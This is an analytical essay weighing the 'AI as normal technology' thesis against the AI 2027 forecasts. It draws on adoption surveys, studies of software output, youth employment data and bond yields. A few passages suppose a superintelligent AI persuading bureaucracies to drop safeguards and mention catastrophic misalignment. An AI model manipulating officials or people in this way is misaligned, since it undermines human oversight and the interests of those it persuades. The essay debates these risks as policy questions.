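The more easily the boldest adopters can take customers from their competitors, the more they can speed up adoption by everyone else. If firms that have rebuilt themselves around AI start with 5% of an industry's sales and their share grows by 40% a year, they will have half the industry's sales in about seven years. At 10% a year, they would need about 24 years. An online bookkeeping service might manage the faster rate, but a new hospital probably couldn't, because it needs land, licences, nurses and the trust of local people. Alexander's argument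 therefore works well for some industries and badly for others, and Kapoor and Narayanan likewise expect different timescales in different sectors.

Even rapid adoption may add little to output. According to the guide in AI as Normal Technology, lawyers and scientists compete fiercely. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write ten times as many documents, the judge has more to read but neither side gains an advantage.

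The AI Futures Project also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, and some people drive passably after ten or twenty hours. So the two decades that self-driving cars took may show only that current AI learns badly from experience. If later systems learn from as few examples as people do, they won't need the long loop of data collection. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that researchers will find a single method that learns efficiently in every setting, though they don't rule it out.

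The critics have the stronger argument about learning, but someone also has to check that the cars are safe. Suppose human drivers cause one death for every 100 million miles. If the new cars were exactly as dangerous, they would have about a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death. A company therefore needs roughly that many miles without a death to show convincingly that its cars are safer. At 50,000 miles per car per year, this would take 1,000 cars six years and 10,000 cars about seven months. Faster learning doesn't reduce the miles required, but a bigger fleet can cover them sooner if a city allows that many unproven cars onto its streets. So institutions can limit how fast a technology spreads even when the technology itself doesn't, but they could also choose to move much faster than they did before.

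Institutions can be slow when nothing forces them to change, as in air traffic control, but they can move fast when the benefit is large and obvious. In 2020, regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, although a new vaccine normally takes far longer. Very capable AI might produce more cases like this.

### AI laboratories as the first adopters

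AI could have enormous effects before most of the economy has adopted it if a few important organisations adopt it first. The AI Futures Project names AI companies, governments and the military. It emphasises the companies most, because AI could help them build better AI. The reasons for slow adoption in hospitals don't apply to these companies, which face little regulation, have staff who know the tools better than anyone, and can use a new model before the public has heard of it.

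Events since then support this part of the reply. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That estimate is uncertain, but few hospitals, if any, seem to have doubled the pace of any of their work with AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that their argument would hold even if research into AI methods sped up without limit. They reason that benefits and harms come from using AI in the world, so even a very capable model changes little if it stays in the laboratory. *AI as Normal Technology* adds that AI which improves itself still won't become superintelligent, because better design can't remove obstacles outside the system. For example, an AI that needs the results of a five-year drug trial can't get them by rewriting its own code. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely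 if AI does learn to improve itself.

Some outside obstacles have already weakened. In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that building products would stay slow because general learning methods had not replaced the ordinary software around them. A social network's recommendation system, for example, can need about a million lines of such software. This argument is weaker now than it was in April 2025, because Anthropic's engineers have since used AI to multiply the amount of code they produce. AI can evidently do much of the work of turning AI into products. It may also help with the next stage, for example by showing a firm which of its approvals are unnecessary, though people would still have to agree to drop them.

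The AI Futures Project says a superintelligent system could get that agreement too, by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Much of the disagreement about growth is therefore about whether AI can talk people out of their objections. But AI wouldn't always need to manipulate anyone, because a government that wanted a cancer drug badly enough might shorten the trials on its own.

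The argument from slow adoption is also weaker for harm than for economic growth. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause damage without slow organisational change. They rely on defences to limit such attacks. By the same reasoning, a laboratory or an army could use AI to gain a dangerous lead while offices were still working out how to adopt it.

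### The joint statement

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted the statement that Asterisk published in November 2025. He, Kapoor and Narayanan signed it, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a third *AI 2027* author.

Their agreement depends on the definition of "strong AGI", which they use to mean AI that does virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. It must also learn on the job and adapt to new situations. Both camps say AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, although the *AI 2027* camp thinks it might stop being normal somewhat earlier. Both also say that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within ten years, the world will not be normal at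 all. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

The signatories expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They also thought AI might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. A system that performs very well on average can still make worse mistakes than any person would. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight but wouldn't book one to London by accident and then claim to have succeeded.

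The camps disagree about how strong AGI could come about. Kapoor and Narayanan think no laboratory can build it alone, because it would have to learn through long interaction with the real world. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Its authors' individual median estimates for the arrival of strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. They also think the gap between benchmark scores and useful work is smaller than Kapoor and Narayanan believe, and they treat some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating research.

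The signatories already agree on less than they did. All of them thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* signatories agreed "only barely". Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have since moved their dates much closer, so some of them would probably not sign that sentence again.

The signatories also said that before strong AGI, AI wouldn't be able to work on its own for long periods. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, criticised the announcement. Google's "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, and Google hadn't released the code or the records that would let others check whether the agents had copied existing software. But they accepted that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can make progress on certain kinds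 of task for very long periods. This removes one of the features by which the two camps expected to recognise a normal AI. It doesn't refute the normal technology view, because an AI that runs for a week can still be a tool.

### What would count against the view by 2030

Kapoor and Narayanan have described their thesis as almost tautological. They mean that many readers already accept that new abilities affect society only through a long chain of products, users and institutions. Almost nothing could refute the thesis in that form, because even a very fast transformation would pass through some chain. The claim that the chain takes decades could be refuted, as could several narrower predictions.

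| What happens by 2030 | What follows |
|---|---|
| AI beats experts on all of today's benchmarks | Very little, because both camps expect it |
| A company builds and deploys strong AGI | The normal technology view has failed, as its authors accept |
| AI automates AI research, and its wider effects soon become enormous | The view has failed |
| AI automates AI research, and its wider effects stay gradual | The view gains strong support |
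| AI stops improving, and the economy grows as before | Very little, because nothing has put the obstacles to the test |
| Hospitals and courts let the newest models make high-stakes decisions | The claim of slow adoption in safety-critical fields is wrong |
| AI clearly beats teams of trained human forecasters on political events | One of the authors' specific predictions is wrong |

Kapoor and Narayanan's last prediction, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, is already close to being tested. In the summer of 2026, a team of AI systems practically tied with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. A tie fits the prediction, but a clear and lasting lead for AI would refute it. Alexander thinks such a lead is possible because there is no reason why the limit of accuracy should be exactly the best human level. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that people improve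 with their tools, including AI. That is true, but a human team that can consult the same AI can hardly lose by much, which makes the prediction nearly impossible to refute. A fair test would allow the human team only the simple tools mentioned in the original prediction.

An uneventful few years would be weaker evidence for the normal technology view than either camp's supporters might think. Suppose a reader considers the two views equally likely. She gives an ordinary-looking world in early 2029 a 95% chance if the normal technology view is right and a 60% chance if the *AI 2027* view is right, since the median forecasts behind it in 2025 were 2030 or later. Seeing such a world should raise her probability for the normal technology view only from 50% to about 61%. If newer forecasts from the *AI 2027* camp imply a 30% chance instead of 60%, the same observation raises it to 76%, because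 an ordinary-looking 2029 is a better test of forecasts with earlier dates.

A forecast of AI's progress up to 2026, which Kokotajlo published in 2021, gives some support to the distinction between AI's abilities and its effects. According to AI as Normal Technology, his predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded. One person's record can't prove much, but it is rare for the same forecaster to predict both, and this avoids the difficulty of comparing cautious panels with bold individuals.

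The joint statement doesn't list what would change each side's mind, though both sides said they were working on measures that could distinguish their predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system that would report when agents become capable enough to transform a field such as law. Researchers could then watch whether the field changed. This would be more informative than another general benchmark because it would distinguish slow progress in capability from slow adoption. They are expanding the essay into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027.

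### Resilience and restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they respond to Thompson, who finds them convincing on jobs but not on safety. He thinks AI's unforeseen dangers call for extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling certain products. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for measures that address harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restrict people who didn't cause them, or bypass the normal process of making laws.

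Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such restrictions could work for long. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they argue, and rivals can match the best models within months. If restrictions delay the spread of AI by only a few months, they think governments should use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools and power grids. Software that finds security flaws far faster than any person has been freely available for years, and defenders have used it to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier waves of attacks did real damage before defences improved, and they don't expect this transition to be smooth.

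The AI Futures Project thinks this would fail against a hostile superintelligent system. Good passwords and spam filters protect people against ordinary criminals, but they don't protect a government against a foreign intelligence agency, which may have recruited one of the government's own staff. The project therefore prioritises alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Kapoor and Narayanan support such research but call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks, because nobody has established that its true probability is above zero. Alexander answers that governments faced the same kind of uncertainty about COVID-19 in early 2020, and that waiting for proof was a mistake.

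Some precautions are worth taking on either view, but justifying the more burdensome ones requires at least a rough probability that AI isn't normal. Suppose a restriction does society 1 unit of harm if AI turns out to be normal and prevents 20 units if it doesn't. It is then worthwhile if the chance that AI isn't normal exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Kapoor and Narayanan reject such calculations because they think the probabilities have no sound basis. They also warn that restrictions could make matters worse, because a country that relied on them would be unprepared when a cheaper way to train models appeared, which is a reason to doubt the figure of 20. But a government that declines to restrict AI is still betting that the danger is small enough, even if it never estimates a probability.

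The argument against drastic measures doesn't apply to every AI law. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, points out that the argument leaves open how to regulate present harms such as deepfakes. The signatories in Asterisk agreed on several rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI, including independent audits, whistleblower protections and public reports on safety. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on proposals that both camps support.

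## What the use of AI shows so far

By 2026 AI was widely used, and national output still looked fairly ordinary. People who call AI a normal technology and people who expect it to transform the economy soon would both predict this at this stage, so it is weak evidence for either view.

The two views differ more on statistics that researchers can already measure. Their supporters haven't formally forecast most of these, so the table gives what their arguments seem to imply for the next few years.

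| What to observe | If AI is a normal technology | If AI will soon transform the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopt AI | They use it for a few tasks and reorganise slowly | They soon hand whole functions over to it |
| Better coding tools | Much more code, but people limit the number of finished products | Finished products catch up as AI takes over checking and release |
| Jobs | Hiring shifts gradually | Losses speed up and reach experienced workers |
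| AI companies' revenue | Growth slows once customers have found the easy uses | Revenue keeps multiplying until it is a noticeable share of the economy |

The adoption figures don't show many firms trying AI and giving it up. Someone who thinks the technology itself will disappoint would expect that pattern.

### Firms that use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a national sample of employers whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In September 2023 only 3.7% said they had, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The share was about 9% in mid-2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

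Those answers were about AI used "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the bureau changed the wording to "any business function". A bakery owner who uses ChatGPT to write to suppliers would probably answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Under the new wording, between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), found a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months.

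Joining the two series makes adoption appear to roughly double within months. Nobody knows how much of that increase is real, so the writer Dror Poleg leaves a visible break between them in his chart of the data. The trends within the two series are also hard to interpret. The share rose by about a quarter of a percentage point a month under the old wording and half a point under the new one, which suggests that adoption sped up. But relative to its level, the share grew by about 4% a month before the change and 2.5% a month since, which suggests that it slowed down.

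Counting firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Census Bureau researchers found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. In information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% of very large firms used it. Workers at a firm that uses AI don't necessarily use it themselves, since only one department may have adopted it.

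Most firms that use AI still use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of them use it in three or fewer business functions. The normal technology view would predict this, but one measurement can't show how fast firms go from three functions to ten. Repeating the measurement a year later would be more informative than finding another rise in the share of firms using AI.

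### The comparison with computers and the internet

Individuals took up AI faster than firms did. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. This is the company's own count, in which a person who asks for one recipe counts the same as a person who works with ChatGPT all day.

How fast AI has spread depends heavily on what counts as use. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites survey figures from Bick and colleagues showing that in late 2024 nearly 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but only 23% of workers used it for work in a given week and 9% did so daily.

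Bick, Blandin and Deming, who ran that survey, found that generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer did, and faster than computers or the internet once they included use at home. They measured the computer's spread from the release of the IBM PC in 1981. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) dates the first mass-market personal computers to 1977, and starting four years earlier would make the computer's spread look much slower. That paper also compares AI with electric motors, but the historical data on motors cover their capacity in factories, not the number of people who used them.

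In the 1980s, an employer had to spend thousands of dollars to put a computer on someone's desk, so the same share of users also reflected a larger commitment than it does with AI. AI's rapid early adoption is therefore weak evidence about how quickly firms will reorganise.

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution avoided having to define AI use by measuring how much the mix of occupations in the United States changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They compared this with the changes after computers and the internet arrived. Money reported in October 2025 that the recent change looked much like the earlier ones, and like the change in a period from 2016 with no technological breakthrough. Part of the recent change had begun in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. If AI were already reorganising work unusually fast, the mix of occupations is one of the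 first places the effect should have appeared, though the data end before the large improvement in AI agents.

### Code and finished software

Software is the best place to look for early effects, because AI is better at programming than at most work and programmers adopted it early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its technology chief told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are bundles of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check. The average more than doubled, from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

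AI probably didn't cause all of that. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among co-workers whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compared AI users only with developers who had not yet started, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the most eager may have changed other habits at the same time.

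As far as the researchers could tell, the extra pull requests were real work. They were larger than before, and many added features or fixed faults. But nobody measured what the added code was worth to customers. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed also fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't later reverse a larger proportion of changes, though that figure would not capture faults that develop slowly.

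He and his colleagues consider the company close to an ideal case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Even there, the gain was about 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Large firms such as banks and insurers have a lot of old software.

More code matters to the economy only if it leads to software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because few comparable programmers still used no AI. The table gives the estimated effects of the first tools, which only completed lines of code, and of all tools together, including agents that work alone.

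| Measure | Early autocomplete tools | All AI tools together |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | About 40% | 180% |
| Projects worked on | – | 50% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 10% | 30% |

The weak-link argument predicts the steep fall from commits to releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose for the whole economy. With an elasticity of 0.25, output would rise by only about 26% if AI could do unlimited amounts of half of a job at no cost.

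The two columns also allow a rough test of whether better tools are removing the human bottleneck. The gain in releases was about a quarter of the gain in commits with autocomplete, and a sixth with all the tools. Releases rose with each generation of tools, but AI's ability to write code improved faster than teams' ability to finish products. If agents were taking over the whole process, the two gains should have moved closer together.

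This study has weaknesses too. Developers might adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, although the researchers found no similar jump when people adopted tools without AI. Most of the data come from public projects, so they largely leave out the private software that companies run on. Releases may also contain more than they used to, in which case counting them understates the gain.

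To check whether customers benefited, Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the marketplaces. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. People also have limited time for apps, so total use might stay limited even if AI wrote perfect ones.

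Other estimates are lower still. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI's style in 30 million commits. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this has raised the amount of code programmers publish each quarter by only 3.6%. Their figure covers programmers in general, not just keen users, which may explain much of the gap with the higher estimates. AI can write a large share of code without adding much to the total if it mostly writes what people would have written anyway.

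AI use is spreading in business, but the share of firms reporting an effect on earnings has not grown. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating earnings stayed at 37%. These are managers' own estimates, and few managers can know what earnings would have been without AI. A firm whose gain grew from 1% to 5% would also count the same in both years, so the effects could be growing even though the share is not.

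### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is affecting jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated their study of payroll records, which cover 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. So young people's employment in the more exposed occupations is about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones.

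Experienced workers show no such gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more. The decline was largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and absent where they use it as an aid. One possible reason beginners fared worse is that AI can supply what is in textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate knows, but not what people learn on the job.

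The gap has widened since July 2025, when it was 15%, but more slowly than before. It grew by almost half a percentage point a month until then, and has grown by slightly more than a third of a point a month since. AI improved enormously in the past year, so if the effect closely followed AI's abilities, it should have grown faster. However, one year's change is too noisy to support a strong conclusion, and firms may take time to respond to new models.

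In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll sample does.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. Managers find it harder to train and supervise beginners over video calls, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predict a fall in juniors' share of hires that is about five percentage points larger in occupations that score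 high on the measure than in those that score low. When the two are analysed together, the effect of remote work remains and that of AI mostly vanishes.

The timing supports their case. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Lambert and Schindler also looked at what firms did instead of what their occupations made possible, and found that firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in remote-friendly occupations and no consistent harm from AI exposure, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

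But the jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, so the estimates depend on the few occupations where the rankings differ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap they found remains after adjusting for remote work, and remote work doesn't obviously explain why the decline is larger where AI replaces tasks than where it assists. Lambert and Schindler's analysis also stops at 2025, and they don't rule out strong effects of AI later. A better test would follow firms that call their staff back to the office. If remote work is the cause, those firms should start hiring beginners again even as AI improves.

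### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's monthly household survey to check whether the class of 2026 had unusual trouble finding work this summer, as it should have if AI were making office careers harder to enter. Graduates aged 22 to 25 had an unemployment rate of 7.3% from June to August, higher than a year earlier but within the normal range, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων*. The rate didn't rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Including graduates who want a job but aren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly either.

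Another study of graduates, *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, Census Bureau, 2026), found worse outcomes. It ranked college subjects by the AI exposure of the jobs their graduates used to take. In the most exposed subjects, graduates' initial employment fell by five percentage points and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries.

Both findings can be true. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café still counts as employed. If the most exposed subjects accounted for a fifth of graduates, a five-point fall in those graduates' employment rate would raise joblessness among all graduates by only one point. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of almost two points between one year and the next if the household survey reached 1,500 recent graduates each summer. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore good evidence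 against a sudden collapse in graduate hiring, but not against moderate harm in a few subjects.

### Revenue and national productivity

AI companies' revenue is the fastest-growing of these figures and one of the least certain. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. In August, Reuters reported, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion. None of these numbers is audited. "Annualised" usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company the figure is much higher than its actual revenue over the past year.

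If both recent reports are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year. That is less than half a per cent of US output, which is roughly $30 trillion, and some of their customers are abroad. Revenue on this scale shows that businesses find AI worth buying, but not how much more they produce with it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI tool rose by a factor of about 20 between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while each developer's pull requests rose by a factor of only 1.7. Customers like this one could multiply AI companies' revenue without a matching rise in output.

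But another tenfold rise would bring total revenue to more than 4% of US output, and firms would be unlikely to keep paying that unless AI saved or earned them at least as much. Revenue that high would fit the normal technology view only if the benefits came without much reorganisation.

National productivity statistics are a poor test of AI's effects for now. About a third of US employees work at firms that use AI. If AI had raised output per worker at those firms by 3%, national productivity would be about 1% higher, or 0.3 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release. Productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI. A 10% gain at those firms would add almost a percentage point a year, which should be visible over several years. US growth of about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025 shows no clear sign of such a gain. Building data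 centres makes the statistics harder to interpret, because it adds to measured output whether or not anyone benefits from the AI they run.

### Results that would separate the views

The gap between code and releases is the most useful of these observations because it comes from the work where AI is strongest and has had the best chance to change the result. For now, both this gap and the narrow use of AI within firms favour the normal technology view. Neither is strong evidence against the view that a transformation will start inside AI laboratories, where METR found that progress had sped up.

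Demirer and colleagues' data also end before the models of summer 2026. If a repeat of their study found that releases were rising as fast as commits, and that people were using the new software, the human bottleneck would be easing in the software industry, where we would expect that to happen first. If commits rose tenfold and releases still rose by only a third, it would be hard to argue that better models alone will soon transform slower industries.

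The employment figures don't yet show which view is right, mainly because researchers disagree about whether AI caused the decline. A similar gap among workers in their forties would be much harder to blame on the difficulty of training beginners remotely, or to reconcile with the view that AI will bring gradual change over decades.

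## What interest rates imply about expectations

The price of a thirty-year bond depends partly on how investors expect people to live in the 2050s. In January 2023, *AGI and the EMH*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, used bond prices to test the claim that transformative AI is coming soon. The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) is the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates would be far higher if investors believed the claim, so either investors thought transformative AI unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or bonds were severely mispriced.

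If people expected AI to bring either great wealth or extinction, they would save less and try to borrow more, which would push real interest rates up. Someone who expects to be a hundred times richer in 2045 has little reason to give up a holiday now to have more money then, and someone who expects humanity to be extinct by 2045 has no reason to save for that year at all. Share prices are harder to interpret because hope of an AI boom may raise them while fear of extinction lowers them.

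### The formula for the real interest rate

Economists often summarise this reasoning in a formula for the real interest rate, r:

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² + h

The first term, ρ, is impatience, or how much less people value something just because they have to wait a year for it. The last, h, is the yearly chance of extinction. Chow and colleagues include h in ρ, which gives the same result.

The average growth rate of consumption is g, measured in logarithms, which makes little difference at ordinary growth rates. How much growth matters depends on γ, people's dislike of uneven consumption. Once people are twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. The less that dollar will be worth, the less reason they have to save for a rich future.

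Uncertainty about growth, σ, by contrast, lowers the interest rate, because people who fear a bad future save as a precaution. In ordinary times the effect is small. If γ is 1 and σ is 2%, uncertainty lowers the rate by only 0.02 percentage points. If AI made the future so unpredictable that σ rose to 10%, uncertainty would lower the rate by 0.5 percentage points.

If impatience is 1%, growth is 2% and γ is 1, the real rate is 1% + 2%, or 3%, ignoring uncertainty and extinction. If everyone knew that growth was about to reach 30%, the real rate would be 31%. Chow and colleagues use this comparison and point out that the real rates in their data never exceeded 5%.

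### A bond when nobody is sure about AI

Investors who take AI seriously are rarely certain about it, and their uncertainty changes the answer a great deal. The following illustration doesn't come from Chow and colleagues. Suppose growth stays at 2% for ten years, then jumps to 30% with probability p and otherwise remains at 2%. A bond pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years and nothing before then.

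If growth is certain to stay at 2%, the bond is worth e^(−0.03 × 30), or about 41 cents today. If growth is certain to jump, people will be almost 500 times as rich when the bond pays out and will hardly notice another dollar, so the bond is worth e^(−(0.03 × 10 + 0.31 × 20)), or about 0.15 cents. If investors are unsure, the price is the probability-weighted average of these two values. Because the second value is almost zero, the price is close to (1 − p) × 41 cents, where p is the probability of a jump, and the yield rises by about −ln(1 − p)/30.

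| Probability that growth jumps to 30% | Price of the bond | Real yield | Rise in yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.7 cents | 3.0% | – |
| 10% | 36.6 cents | 3.35% | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 30.5 cents | 3.95% | 0.95 points |
| 50% | 20.4 cents | 5.3% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 4.2 cents | 10.6% | 7.6 points |
| 100% | 0.15 cents | 21.7% | 18.7 points |

Even odds put the yield below the midpoint between 3% and 21.7%, which is about 12%. The bond keeps its full value in the half of cases where nothing unusual happens, so its price can't fall by more than half.

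A real yield of 3% is therefore strong evidence that investors as a group aren't confident of explosive growth within ten years, but very weak evidence that they give it less than a 10% chance, because yields often move by a third of a point for unrelated reasons.

The same formula works for extinction, since a bond is worthless if nobody is alive to collect the payment. The median AI researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power at 5%. Even if that were entirely the chance of extinction within thirty years, it would add only −ln(0.95)/30, or 0.17 percentage points, to the yield. Low interest rates therefore can't show that such worries are mistaken, or even that investors don't share them.

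Interest rates are also a poor guide to smaller accelerations in growth. If investors were certain that growth would rise from 2% to 5% after ten years, the thirty-year yield would rise by 2 points with γ at 1, but by only 1 point with γ at 0.5, and economists' estimates of γ differ by more than 0.5. But a 50% chance of 30% growth would raise the yield by more than 2 points with either value of γ, because growth that fast would make the bond nearly worthless under both. Halperin concedes this limit in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March 2026. He said that growth of 10% or more would certainly push rates up a lot, but that 5% growth would be hard to detect in them. So bond yields can't settle the disagreement between LEAP's median expert, who expects 5% growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and economists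 who expect 3.5%.

### Growth and real rates in the past

The formula is a theory, so Chow and colleagues checked whether real rates have been higher when people expected faster growth. For *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they collected professional ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. They took some real rates from inflation-protected bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. For countries without such bonds, they subtracted forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds. They also tried to remove the extra interest that investors demand from governments that might not repay.

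When forecasters raised their growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, and by about half a point on average. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-protected bonds also tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

This supports the direction of the effect, but changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates. The evidence on later growth comes from fewer independent cases than it seems to, because the decades overlap. For example, those that began in 2005 and 2006 share nine years. The 2023 paper doesn't establish cause and effect either, because the test planned for that purpose, using news about patents, wasn't finished. Professional forecasters have never expected growth anywhere near 30%, so applying these results to an AI boom requires extrapolating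 far beyond the data.

Earlier studies found a much weaker link between growth and real interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) list five in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, published between 2013 and 2024, in which the relationship was modest or even negative. They note that these studies used short-term interest rates, different estimates of expected inflation, or both.

Chow and colleagues think these choices hid the link. When a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation, growth usually slows for a year or two, so high short-term rates often go with low growth even if high long-term rates go with high growth. Estimates of expected inflation based on past inflation can also be badly wrong. In September 2023 US prices had risen by 3.7% over the previous year, and a simple model would have predicted the same again, but professional forecasters expected 2.7%. A one-point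 error is twice the average effect that Chow and colleagues were trying to measure. These are good reasons to prefer their method. But the US government has issued inflation-protected bonds only since 1997, so the data cover too short a period to measure the strength of the link precisely.

There is much less evidence that fear of extinction raises interest rates. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on the question, so they relied on studies of how people behave when they expect to live longer or die sooner. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and life expectancy rose, people there saved more and spent more on education. A comparison of 19 mostly rich countries in the 1980s found that people tended to save less where fear of nuclear war was greater. But these countries differ in many other ways, and people who expect to die soon may still save for their children, a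 reason that disappears if they expect everyone to die.

### Yields since 2022

The real yield on thirty-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022, just before Chow and colleagues published their essay. It has since risen, with monthly averages of 2.58% in December 2025 and 2.66% in April 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. In August 2026 the government sold thirty-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years (Enna 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*).

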